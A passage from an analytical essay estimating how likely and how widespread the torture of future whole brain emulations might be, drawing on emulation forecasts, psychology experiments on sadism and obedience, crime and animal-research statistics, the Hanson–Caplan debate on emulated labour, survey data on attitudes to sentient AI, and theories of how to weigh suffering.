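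Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of brain emulation research, is more optimistic still. His 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and they assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He allows for ten times the cost and another 20 to 50 years for the human emulation. In 2023 he had found the idea absurd, but he changed his mind after better ways of enlarging tissue, labelling neurons and tracing them convinced him that mapping a mouse brain could take about five years. A Wellcome Trust report had estimated up to 17. Other researchers haven't moved as far, and MIT's McGovern Institute still estimates 10 to 15 years for the mouse.

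The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (May 2026) said that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years and, more vaguely, that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". The small-animal prediction allows an early test of the neuroscientists' forecasts. They gave only a 10% chance of a roundworm emulation by 2035. If someone convincingly emulates a worm or a fly before then, their dates for larger brains will look too late.

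Older forecasts show little agreement. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 poll of 26 technology experts, whose median date for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulated many combinations of progress in scanning, computing, funding and neuroscience. It gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. When emulation came early in the simulations, this was usually because a fairly crude version was good enough. Crude emulations would also tend to cost less to run, including for anyone who wanted to torture them.

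### Whether AI would bring emulation forward

The neuroscientists answered in autumn 2024, and it is unclear how many of them considered that AI might do much of their work. Expectations of AI have since become quite concrete. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

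The argument that AI will bring emulation forward by decades starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost all economically valuable work. A few hundred people now work directly on emulation. AGI could add millions of tireless researchers to design experiments, correct the tracing and work out how neurons behave. If AGI arrives by 2040, work that would have taken human researchers until 2125 might then take a few years.

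Schons replies that much of the work is physical. Someone has to prepare and image real tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that goes. The work also has dozens of interdependent steps, so greatly speeding up a few may not speed up the whole much. Researchers may also find that they need hundreds of different molecular labels to model a neuron properly.

But even if physical work is the bottleneck, it might take only months. A LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), accepts that AI couldn't avoid the laboratory and then estimates how long each stage would take after AGI:

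1. Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because cultured neurons need one to three months to mature.
2. Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, to check the method, would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning a human brain would take 2 to 4 months, with a huge number of microscopes working in parallel.

According to the post, the whole process could take about six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but over a year is more realistic. Its summary says emulation could plausibly follow AGI by several years.

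Failed attempts could make this take much longer. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers discover afterwards that they missed an important molecule, they have to start again with another brain. Learning is the hardest part to get right, because nobody can watch the same synapses at full resolution for days in an intact brain. An emulation might behave normally for a few minutes but go wrong over weeks, and researchers would have to compare it with a living animal for that long to find out. Still, it would take a great many failed rounds of a few months each to add up to 80 years. The laboratory bottleneck is a good reason to doubt that emulation would arrive within months of AGI, but it gives little reason to expect it to take until 2125.

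The post and Schons both rely heavily on the 2025 survey of the field, so they are not independent sources. According to a note in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, its author worked with an AI model, which wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed estimates. The stages are more credible than the number of months given for each.

AI could also remove much of the reason to build emulations. The post estimates that running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than using AI for the same work, and Metaculus forecasters give only a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. People might still want emulations for research or to outlive their bodies. If someone emulates a human brain by 2100, Metaculus forecasters expect at most about 94,000 people to upload themselves in any five-year period, with a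 range from 649 to 17 million. They expect the first emulation to cost $7,620 per subjective hour to run, so a year of torture would cost about $67 million, which would deter most torturers until computing got cheaper.

An emulation that can suffer might also exist before any of these forecasts comes true. Most of them concern a working copy of a brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that an emulation with fixed connections couldn't learn or form new memories. Such an emulation might fail every test of fidelity and still be in pain for the few minutes it ran.

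### Numbers for the formula

The surveys and forecasts support a P(built) of between 10% (the neuroscientists' median) and 50% (the Metaculus median) for a human emulation by about 2075. Someone who expects AGI within twenty years and thinks people will still want emulations afterwards could reasonably go higher. The neuroscientists' answers support a P(built) of about 40% to 90% for a human emulation at any time, depending on whether one trusts what they said about preserved brains or about dates.

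The 88% is best treated as an upper bound on P(can suffer | built), and the surveys don't provide a lower bound. Using the share of philosophers who favour functionalism as a rough credence would give 36%, but someone convinced by Seth or Searle would put the probability far lower.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| P(built) by about 2075 | 10% | 50% |
| P(can suffer \| built) | 36% | 88% |
| Both | 3.6% | 44% |

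The high figure is about twelve times the low one, but counting identical copies can make a thousandfold difference.

The expected hours of torture depend on how emulation arrives, so each possible future needs its own estimate. If emulation arrives early because AGI made it easy, computing will probably also be cheap, with many machines to run copies on. If it arrives in 2125 after a century of slow laboratory work, the first emulations may be rare and closely guarded.

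## Evidence from human behaviour on who would torture emulations

The hours of torture in the formula also depend on what people would do with emulations. Nobody has had one yet, so the evidence comes from how people treat other victims in their power and how they treat things they believe can't be victims. An emulation might suffer severely in at least five ways, not all of which are torture as defined earlier.

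| Route | Is it torture? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty for pleasure | Yes | Experiments on sadism; child abuse imagery |
| Extortion | Yes, if the extortionist carries out the threat | Online extortion |
| Punishment | Yes, if the state intends severe suffering | Long prison sentences |
| Painful experiments | Only if researchers cause severe pain on purpose; otherwise neglect | Statistics on laboratory animals |
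| Forced labour | Exploitation, unless the owner uses severe pain to make the emulation work | The history of slavery |

### Cruelty for pleasure

Some ordinary people enjoy cruelty, and psychologists have observed a mild form of it in the laboratory. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments, each with usable data from 71 psychology students.

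In the first, students had to choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice water. Those who chose to kill were given a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, each with a name, to grind up. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27% of the students chose to kill and another 27% chose to help. The students had also answered a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Students who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of making a crueller choice. Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't.

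Some of the 27% may have chosen the grinder only because they preferred it to the toilets, so the figure doesn't show how many students enjoy killing. The researchers deliberately offered no pleasant option because they expected most people to take it. The link with the questionnaire was also fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left gender and fear of bugs out of the analysis.

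In the second experiment, students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with up to five seconds of loud noise, but the opponent always set the blast to zero. For 32 students, blasting took no effort, while the other 39 had to count letters in paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast. Students who scored high on sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts when blasting was easy, but only sadism seemed to matter when it took work.

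This last result would be important if it held up, because it would mean that some people will give something up to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them. But with the other traits taken into account, an association this strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis included only 27 of the 39 students. In *Disentangling Counter-Empathy*, a study of several hundred people, everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 to 0.44 with stated willingness to inflict the harms described in short stories. This gives the result some support, though stated willingness is weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

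The easy condition is probably closer to the case of emulations, since a torturer might only have to start a program. If so, people with little desire to be cruel might also join in, as the students who scored high on psychopathy did. Still, a few seconds of noise is far milder than torture, and we can't tell from these experiments how many people would torture an emulation.

### Victims who aren't real

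Many people torment characters in The Sims, and others describe online how they enjoy putting chatbot characters through gory or distressing scenes. The usual objection to treating this as evidence about emulations is that these people believe nobody suffers, and would stop if they thought somebody did.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. In one version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum.

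*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated Milgram's set-up with a computer-generated woman as the victim. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her protest, demand to stop and finally slump forward. The other eleven got her answers as text, without any protests.

| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
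|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate before the test | 70 | 78 |
| Average heart rate near the end | 78 | 79 |

Two of the people who could see the virtual victim stressed the correct answers as they read out the options, to help her. So people can feel sympathy for a victim they know isn't real, and most would presumably feel more for one they believed was real, which supports the usual reply. But about three-quarters of those who saw her gave every shock, perhaps because they thought there was no good reason to stop.

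The text group is harder to interpret because its members neither saw the woman nor received any protests. Either difference could explain why they were calmer. An emulation's owner could reproduce both conditions by turning off its face and voice.

*An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* describes an experiment in which Milgram had two confederates demand stronger shocks. It reports that participants tended to choose the lowest shocks possible when the confederates were absent. Milgram's findings on obedience are therefore better evidence about employees whose boss orders them to hurt an emulation than about people who would do it for fun.

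Most players probably torment videogame characters because they believe nobody suffers. This is less reassuring than it seems, because many people may torment emulations for the same reason, and nothing an emulation did could prove them wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan predicted on Econlib (2016) that we would treat emulations worse than we treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters, because human sympathy disappears once people learn that something is machinery on the inside. Slater's results suggest that sympathy doesn't disappear as completely as he claims.

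Other evidence points in both directions. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* mentions a study in which people considered it more permissible to harm animals, and especially objects, than human beings. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, describes an experiment in which people who felt more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. People might be reluctant to harm an emulation because it thinks almost exactly as a human does, or they might find harming it more permissible because it looks like a file.

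Learning that the victim is real might not deter a minority of people. The students in Buckels and colleagues' experiments believed their victims were real, and some enjoyed hurting them. The researchers also asked the students how much they enjoyed violence in games and films, with items such as liking realistic blood spurts. High scorers gave somewhat stronger blasts when blasting was easy, but the correlation was only 0.33 in a group of about 32, which isn't statistically significant.

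### Crimes with files

Child abuse imagery is the closest existing parallel to the torture of emulations, a private crime whose victims could be copied. American internet companies must report suspected imagery to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The centre received about 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. The number fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies began to bundle related reports.

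These figures count reports rather than offenders. Many reports concern the same widely shared files, and much of the rise reflects better detection. Britain's National Crime Agency estimated in 2023 that 680,000 to 830,000 adults in the country (1.3% to 1.6%) pose some degree of sexual risk to children. That estimate includes people who offend offline.

The motive is mostly sexual, so we can't use 1.5% as the share of people who would torture an emulation. But the figures show that a serious crime can be common despite severe penalties and near-universal disgust, if people can commit it at home with files. They are also evidence against the idea that easy copying makes little difference.

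Emulations could be worse than abuse images because each copy can suffer. A thousand people who download the same image add to the harm its victim suffers, but if a thousand people download an emulation and torture it, there are a thousand new victims, and people who would only have been viewers become torturers. They could also be harder to catch. Companies catch offenders largely because offenders share files, whereas someone who torments an emulation on their own computer need not send anything to anyone.

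### Extortion with copies

Someone who steals an emulation could threaten to torture it unless the original person or their family pays. A former partner might steal and torture one out of spite. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, partly because it could lead to torture, though he thinks they would have many ways to guard against theft.

Online extortion is already common. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 86,000 complaints about it in 2024. Most extortionists threaten to publish something embarrassing or to withhold stolen data, which costs them almost nothing. Torture would require computing time, and they wouldn't need to carry it out to get paid. They could run the emulation briefly, have it answer a question that would otherwise require the original person, and then send a fake video of it screaming.

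Some extortionists would carry out the threat anyway. Ransomware gangs publish the files of victims who don't pay so that future victims will believe their threats, and the same reasoning could lead an extortionist to torture an emulated copy in front of witnesses. This incentive grows stronger as more people suspect that such torture is faked.

Interrogation may be a bigger danger than ransom, since a person's emulation knows their passwords and secrets. Governments torture prisoners for information even though prisoners often lie to make it stop. Amnesty International said in 2014 that it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. An interrogator could try one method on an emulation, reset it and try another, then check whether the answers agree. That would remove one practical objection to torture, that it produces unreliable information.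 But anyone who can read memories directly from the file has no need to hurt the emulation.

The most frightening extortion threats assume that emulations can run at impossible speeds. To inflict a million subjective years of torture for every minute of delay, an extortionist would have to run an emulation about 500 billion times faster than a brain. The human-sized network that Lu and colleagues built ran at least 65 times slower than real time. An extortionist with realistic hardware could still threaten far more torture than any kidnapper can today, but not an unlimited amount.

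### Punishment

In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed on an Oxford ethics blog how future technology might lengthen prison sentences. She began with a couple in England who had starved and beaten a four-year-old boy to death, and whose minimum sentence of thirty years might seem too lenient. She described the possibility of uploading a criminal's mind and running it a million times faster than normal. The criminal would then serve a thousand years in less than nine hours, which would be much cheaper for taxpayers than the same sentence in a normal prison. She raised this as an ethical question and did not recommend it.

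A thousand-year sentence served alone in an empty room would almost certainly be torture, though one served in a pleasant virtual town with company might not be. The United Nations' minimum rules for prisoners forbid solitary confinement for more than fifteen consecutive days, and a thousand years is about 24,000 times that limit. A government could still deny that it was torture, because the UN Convention against Torture exempts pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. The definition used here has no such exemption.

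Existing punishments give some reason to expect that governments would want to torture emulations. American courts have imposed sentences of hundreds or even thousands of years, though these are symbolic because the prisoner dies first. An emulated prisoner could serve the whole sentence, and the government would no longer have the cost of a cell as a reason to release them. But most wealthy countries have abolished flogging and execution, even though both are cheap, so cost isn't all that restrains governments. A regime that already tortures prisoners is more likely to use emulation this way than a British court is.

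### Painful experiments

Governments publish figures on how much pain researchers cause laboratory animals. European Union law requires researchers to classify the severity of each procedure. "Severe" means that the animal is likely to experience severe pain, suffering or distress, or a moderate amount for a long time. In 2017, researchers in the EU used animals about 9.6 million times. They classified 51% of these uses as mild, 32% as moderate and 11% as severe. In the remaining 6%, the animal never woke from the anaesthetic. Researchers therefore made about a million severe uses of animals in a year, under one of the world's stricter systems of regulation.

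Most of this is not torture as defined here. A researcher who gives a mouse cancer to test a drug expects the mouse to suffer, but would be happy to get the same result without it. In some pain research, however, the researcher needs the animal to be in pain. Researchers who tested painkillers on human emulations might have to cause the emulations severe pain on purpose. Other emulations, especially early ones, would suffer because of mistakes.

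The animal figures probably overstate how readily laboratories would hurt human emulations, since ethics committees protect human subjects much more than mice. But a committee that regarded an emulation as software might not review the experiment at all. The number of subjects could also be much larger, because mice cost money to breed, house and dispose of, and scientists have to justify how many they use. A scientist with a single emulation could run a painful test ten thousand times overnight to get a more precise average.

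### Forced labour

Emulations might work for far less than people do, so many of their owners would want them as workers. Hanson's argument that these workers would mostly not be tortured is the best-developed reason for optimism about emulations. His dispute with his George Mason University colleague Caplan is the most detailed discussion of how owners would behave.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that torture is a poor way to get complicated work out of anyone. He says threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and employers who need creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other incentives. Since people would copy the most productive workers available, he thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody motivates them with pain.

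He supports this with the history of slavery. *The Future of Slavery* distinguishes several arrangements between owners and slaves. Under "full control", the owner dictates the slave's actions and enforces them with pain, as on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields. Under "mixed control", slaves decide many details themselves, rarely suffer pain and keep some of what they earn. Mixed control was more common where work required judgment or where slaves could easily sabotage it. According to *Oarsman Pay Parable*, owners beat artisans and household slaves less than field slaves and paid them more. He expects full control to be inefficient for most emulations because their jobs would be complex.

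Low wages are another reason, because a slave's owner gains only the difference between what the slave produces and what it costs to keep. Hanson expects competition between copies to push wages down towards the cost of running an emulation, which would leave little to take. But he also expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, which weakens this argument. At the top of that range, an owner who paid only the running costs could keep three-quarters of what the emulation would have earned.

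Caplan replies on Econlib (2016) that research on motivation studies workers who are free to quit, and that those who can't quit respond well to terror, even in complex jobs. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of death and quickly gave Stalin a bomb. He also argues that slave owners didn't punish more harshly because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who killed everyone who missed a quota would lose nine-tenths of his workforce if only a tenth could meet it. If the workers were emulations copied from a few well-known people, an owner would know exactly how much to demand.

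The Soviet example is weak. Stalin also rewarded successful scientists with money, cars and country houses, and spies had given them an American bomb design, so it is hard to say how much of their speed came from terror. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had used dozens of articles on productivity for his book and had never seen one claim anything like tortured slaves being the most productive workers in modern jobs. His reply is fair, although economists can't easily study such workers.

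Caplan's point about information is better, but it may imply less torture than he suggests. If owners know exactly what each copy can do, they can set quotas that every frightened copy will meet, and need not punish any of them. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* suggested that an owner could punish one emulation harshly during training, then make many copies that all remember the punishment and fear more of it. A million copies might then work in terror after only one emulation had been tortured. Constant terror could itself be severe suffering, so this would be only a small improvement.

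Hanson's historical claims have problems too. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016), by another blogger, objects that some of them are wrong. For example, Hanson says slaves made up about 10% of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves in the slave states, about a third of the people there.

A deeper problem is that owners don't always want profit. Hanson had assumed that the main harm of slavery in the American South came from owners using pain to extract more work on simple jobs. In a post called *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he wrote that a collection of slave owners' advice to one another had made him reconsider. If some owners hurt slaves because they enjoyed power, they would have done so even though torture is unproductive.

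Hanson is probably right that torture would not be the normal way to manage emulated workers. But he also thinks full control would be more efficient for some jobs, and says that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy. We therefore can't infer much about the share of emulations that would be enslaved from the share of people who are slaves today (about 0.3%, by his figure).

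### Good lives and strong protections

Hanson also expects most emulations to have lives worth living. They would be poor, but they need not go hungry or feel pain, and the productive people whom employers copied would tend to be happy. Even if he is right about most emulations, many others could be tortured. If there were a trillion emulations and only one in a million was being tortured, there would be a million victims. The happy majority matters when deciding whether to create an emulation society, but a decision about spending money to prevent torture within it should depend mostly on the million victims.

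Optimists also argue that a society able to run emulations would protect them as it protects people. In much of the world, the chance of being kidnapped and enslaved was once considerable and is now tiny. If institutions achieved that for humans, they might do the same for emulations. The argument is stronger if emulations become rich or influential, since they would have strong reason to demand protection. Hanson predicts that mind-theft would provoke great moral outrage among them.

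But protection has usually come late for those without power. Jan Mikkelsen, the Econlib commenter who argued that emulations were probably conscious, thought society might go through a long phase in which people did whatever they liked with emulations, as god-kings once did with their subjects. Modern societies protect humans much better than animals, and the 2017 figures on severe procedures come from countries that have had animal welfare laws for decades. Kidnapping became rare partly because a captive takes up space, makes noise and has relatives who call the police. None of this applies to a copied file, and whether laws or technical safeguards could make up for that is a separate question.

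### A few offenders with many copies

Someone in the 2011 discussion accepted that emulation would make torture cheaper, as the internet did with pornography, but doubted that torture would become much more common. They argued that few people want to torture anyone, so a lower price would lead few more people to do it, and that education about which programs can suffer would reduce that number further.

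Even if few people want to torture emulations, they may cause a lot of torture. Suppose only 1,000 people in the world want to do it, and each spends $1,000 a year on it. Together they spend $1 million a year, and the amount of torture this buys depends on the price of running an emulation for one subjective hour.

| Price per subjective hour | Hours of torture a year |
|---|---|
| $7,620 (the Metaculus forecast for the first emulation) | 131 |
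| $10 | 100,000 |
| $0.10 | 10 million |

Doubling the number of offenders would double each figure. The total is 76,200 times larger in the last row than in the first because the price falls.

Still, an offender might not want all the torture that $1,000 can buy. At ten cents an hour, that is 10,000 hours, more than there are in a year. Someone who tortures for pleasure presumably wants to watch, and probably gets bored eventually, as most people do with The Sims. If each of the 1,000 offenders spent ten hours a week torturing a single victim at human speed, the total would be 520,000 hours a year, which is horrifying but only about a twentieth of what they could afford.

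The total becomes enormous only if someone wants more torture than they can watch. One offender who left 10,000 copies running all year would add almost 88 million hours, about 170 times everyone else's total, unless the copies were identical and identical copies count only once. At ten cents an hour, this would cost nearly $9 million, so only a rich person, a company or a government could do it until prices fell further. Some offenders seem to value quantity for its own sake. Police sometimes seize hundreds of thousands of abuse images from one person, more than anyone could look at carefully. Nobody knows how many people would value quantity in the same way when running emulated minds.

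### What base rates can predict

Someone would very likely torture emulations if it were cheap, private and legal. People already do comparable things to children, prisoners and animals, often at considerable risk to themselves, and torturing emulations under those conditions would carry less risk.

The rate is much harder to predict. Surveys and crime figures count offenders, but a single extreme offender could have more victims than all the others combined. A sample of 71 students is very unlikely to include someone who wants to run 10,000 victims at once, and even a sample of 70,000 probably wouldn't if such people are one in a million. The intensity of the suffering is also uncertain, because existing offenders are limited by what a body can survive.

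Who owns the hardware also matters. If emulation arrives slowly and remains expensive, the owners will be laboratories, companies and governments. The most relevant evidence would then be the statistics on animal experiments, the record of state torture, and Milgram's findings about people who follow orders. If it arrives when computing is cheap, anyone might own an emulation, and the studies of sadism and the figures on abuse imagery would be more relevant.

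## Evidence on how people weigh torture, and the moral theories behind the weights

Even a perfect count of the hours of torture that a million dollars would avert wouldn't tell us whether to spend the money. People who agreed on every fact about emulations and their owners could still disagree about four things:

1. Whether an hour of an emulation's agony counts as much as an equally painful hour of a human's.
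2. How much happiness, or relief from milder pain, makes up for an hour of agony.
3. Whether victims who will live a century from now count as much as victims today.
4. How much money, time and freedom people should give up to protect strangers.

The answer to the first question is the moral weight in the formula. The second question matters when the alternative is a project that makes people happy or relieves milder pain. It makes no difference when we compare tortured emulations with tortured prisoners, because treating agony as worse raises the value of helping both. The fourth question determines the size of the budget more than what to spend it on.

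The third, discounting future suffering, can shrink the whole estimate. Someone who thinks suffering matters 1% less for each year it lies in the future will count an hour of torture a century from now as about 37% of an hour today. At 3% a year, it counts as about 5%. Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since people can invest it and their descendants will probably be richer, but those reasons don't make future torture less painful.

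### How much people say they care

The most relevant survey is the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, which the Sentience Institute has run with American adults since 2021. The institute tells respondents that a sentient AI can have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) reported the first wave, with 1,232 people. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) added data from 2023, which brought the total to 3,500. The table gives some results from those years.

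| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them | 82% |
| It is right to protect sentient AIs from vindictive punishment | 76% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48% |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 36% |
| The welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues today | About 25% |

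People were less likely to agree with statements that required more of them. In 2021, they opposed torturing sentient AIs in principle but showed little willingness to demonstrate against their mistreatment. The 2021 percentages also leave out people who had no opinion, about 17% on questions about protection from cruelty. If the same share had no opinion on the question with 82% agreement, only about two-thirds of everyone asked agreed. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that words like "torture" may have prompted people to give the answer that sounded decent, and that some may not have known what "moral circle" meant.

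Survey respondents also rated how much moral concern they think they should show for eleven kinds of AI, including "exact digital copies of human brains". The copies scored 3.33 out of 5 in 2021 and 3.43 in 2023, when they ranked highest of the eleven. That is encouraging for emulations, but nobody can convert 3.43 into a moral weight, because the list has no ordinary human for comparison and the question doesn't specify whether the copies can suffer. A low score could mean that a respondent doubts emulations can suffer or thinks their suffering matters less, which the formula treats as separate factors.

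In the 2024 wave, the average concern across all eleven kinds was 2.94 in a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares this with what Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, calls a representative sample. The 1,510 people in that sample averaged 2.51. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap. Much of the research on digital minds recruits through Prolific, so its results may be off by a similar amount. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but doesn't give the results.

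In 2024, 66% of the representative sample supported banning the development of sentient AI. A ban would protect emulations from torture by preventing them from existing, but support for a ban isn't evidence that people care about emulations. In 2021, people who were more cautious about such technology felt more threatened by AI but were no more concerned for the AIs' welfare. In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) worry that growing fear of AI could reduce support for protecting it. People might then treat sentient AIs as they treat farmed animals, whose suffering they acknowledge but do little about.

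Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied attitudes to mind uploading in 2018. In four studies with a total of 952 participants, people read about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. Those who knew more science fiction tended to approve, while those more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn it. Participants were reacting to what the scientist did, so the results are weak evidence about what anyone would owe the mind in the computer. But they suggest that public attitudes to emulations will partly reflect people's sensitivity to disgust and familiarity with science fiction, neither of which has any bearing on how much an emulation's pain matters.

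### How much happiness makes up for suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, on how people weigh happiness against suffering across whole populations. On average, participants thought a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall.

The ratio of happy to unhappy lives that people require seems to depend heavily on the question. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people what ratio they would require before pushing a button to create a new world. The average answer was about 100 to 1, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. If that average is a mean, a few extreme answers could account for it. The mean would be about 100 to 1 even if 171 people answered 1 to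 1 and one answered 17,000 to 1. Pushing the button also makes a person responsible for every unhappy life in the new world, so people may require a higher ratio than they would when judging a world that already exists.

The center, which campaigns to give extreme suffering priority, cites two other surveys. Brian Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering for extra happy years of life, and about 45% said no number of years would be enough. The Future of Life Institute asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim, but only about a third ranked it first.

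The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with how people behave. Every drive to the beach carries a small risk of burning to death in a crash. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for a minute of extreme suffering should refuse to take that risk for a day by the sea, yet almost nobody refuses. Perhaps people ignore tiny risks, or perhaps the respondents were expressing horror and would eventually name a number of happy years they would accept if someone really offered them.

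People's choices between pains are inconsistent too. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 as the water warmed slightly but still hurt. When they had to repeat one of the two, 22 chose the longer, even though it included all the pain of the shorter and more. They seem to have judged the pain by its worst moment and its end, and mostly ignored how long it lasted. This is a serious problem for using people's preferences to weigh hours of torture.

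Small changes in these weights can have large consequences. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies Caviola and colleagues' asymmetry to the *World Happiness Report*, in which people place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and concludes that the world's total wellbeing is negative. But the ladder doesn't mark where a life goes from good to bad, so the paper has to assume a point. A lower one could make the total positive again.

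### How a tenfold weight changes a ranking

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates a person's view of what matters from their forecast of what will happen. A person's N-ratio is the amount of good they think is needed to offset one unit of bad, and their E-ratio is the proportion of bad to good they expect in the future. If two people both expect twenty hours of happiness for every equally intense hour of suffering, the one with an N-ratio of 10 will think the future is good on balance, and the one with an N-ratio of 100 will think it is bad on balance.

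The same thing happens with projects. Suppose a charity can afford only one of two projects, and its estimates already account for every doubt about whether emulations will exist and can suffer. The first would prevent an expected 1,000 hours of torture among emulations. The second would give people 5,000 hours of happiness as intense as the torture is painful.

| Project | Value at equal weight | Value at tenfold weight on agony |
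|---|---|---|
| Averts 1,000 hours of torture | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Gives 5,000 hours of happiness | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The charity should choose the happiness if it weighs suffering and happiness equally, and prevent the torture if it gives suffering ten times the weight. The ranking changes at a weight of five. But if a third project could spare hospital patients 2,000 hours of equally bad pain, it would beat preventing the torture at any weight, because the weight would multiply the value of both.

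With a higher weight, the charity still needs evidence about whether emulations can suffer. Suppose the 1,000 hours assumed a 50% credence that they can, and the charity lowers that credence to 5%. The first project then averts only 100 expected hours, which count as 1,000 at tenfold weight, so the charity should choose the happiness again.

### Classical utilitarianism

Moral theories differ on all four questions, and the effort they require ranges from almost nothing to almost everything.

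Classical utilitarians think we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering. They give an hour of an emulation's agony the same weight as an hour of a human's if it feels the same, and they give future victims as much weight as present ones. The theory requires people to keep making sacrifices until a further sacrifice would do more harm than good.

A classical utilitarian still doesn't have to spend much on emulations, and should spend nothing if another project does more good per dollar. They might easily conclude that a few researchers are worth paying, because the first million dollars could buy information that affects many later decisions, but that the problem shouldn't be a leading global priority.

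### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused theories prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. A mild version might give agony the tenfold weight from the example. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, goes much further, arguing that preventing extreme suffering should take priority over everything else. He sides with people whose suffering is so bad that, while it lasts, they think nothing could make up for it. He wants to minimise the number of moments of such suffering, wherever and whenever they occur.

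Vinding first questions whether classical utilitarians ever had grounds for thinking that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. He says that, as far as he knows, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never argued for this or even discussed it. That overstates his case, because Sidgwick explicitly described pain as cancelled out by an equal amount of pleasure. But Sidgwick was stating an assumption, not defending it, and Vinding is right that it needs a defence.

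One of Vinding's examples is a roller coaster that two children must either ride together or not at all. One would love it, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both are fine if they stay off. Most people side with the reluctant child, and Vinding thinks many still would no matter how many other children wanted to ride. But people may be objecting to forcing a child onto the ride, rather than judging that her displeasure outweighs the others' fun.

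Dax Cowart's case is more powerful. In 1973 a gas explosion killed his father and severely burned two-thirds of Cowart's skin. He begged to die, but doctors treated him against his will for ten months. He later earned a law degree, married and considered his life happy, yet he wished the doctors had let him die. Vinding refuses to tell someone like Cowart that he is mistaken. But other people survive terrible pain and are glad they lived, and Vinding's principle gives what they thought at the worst moment priority over what they think now. He also admits that someone in bliss might, in principle, judge that their bliss made up for any suffering. He sides with the sufferer because he thinks we should sympathise with whoever is worst off, but this will not persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to agree.

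In Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, a similar conclusion follows from premises that many more people would accept. Roughly, the argument goes:

1. Some number of lives full of terrible suffering is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
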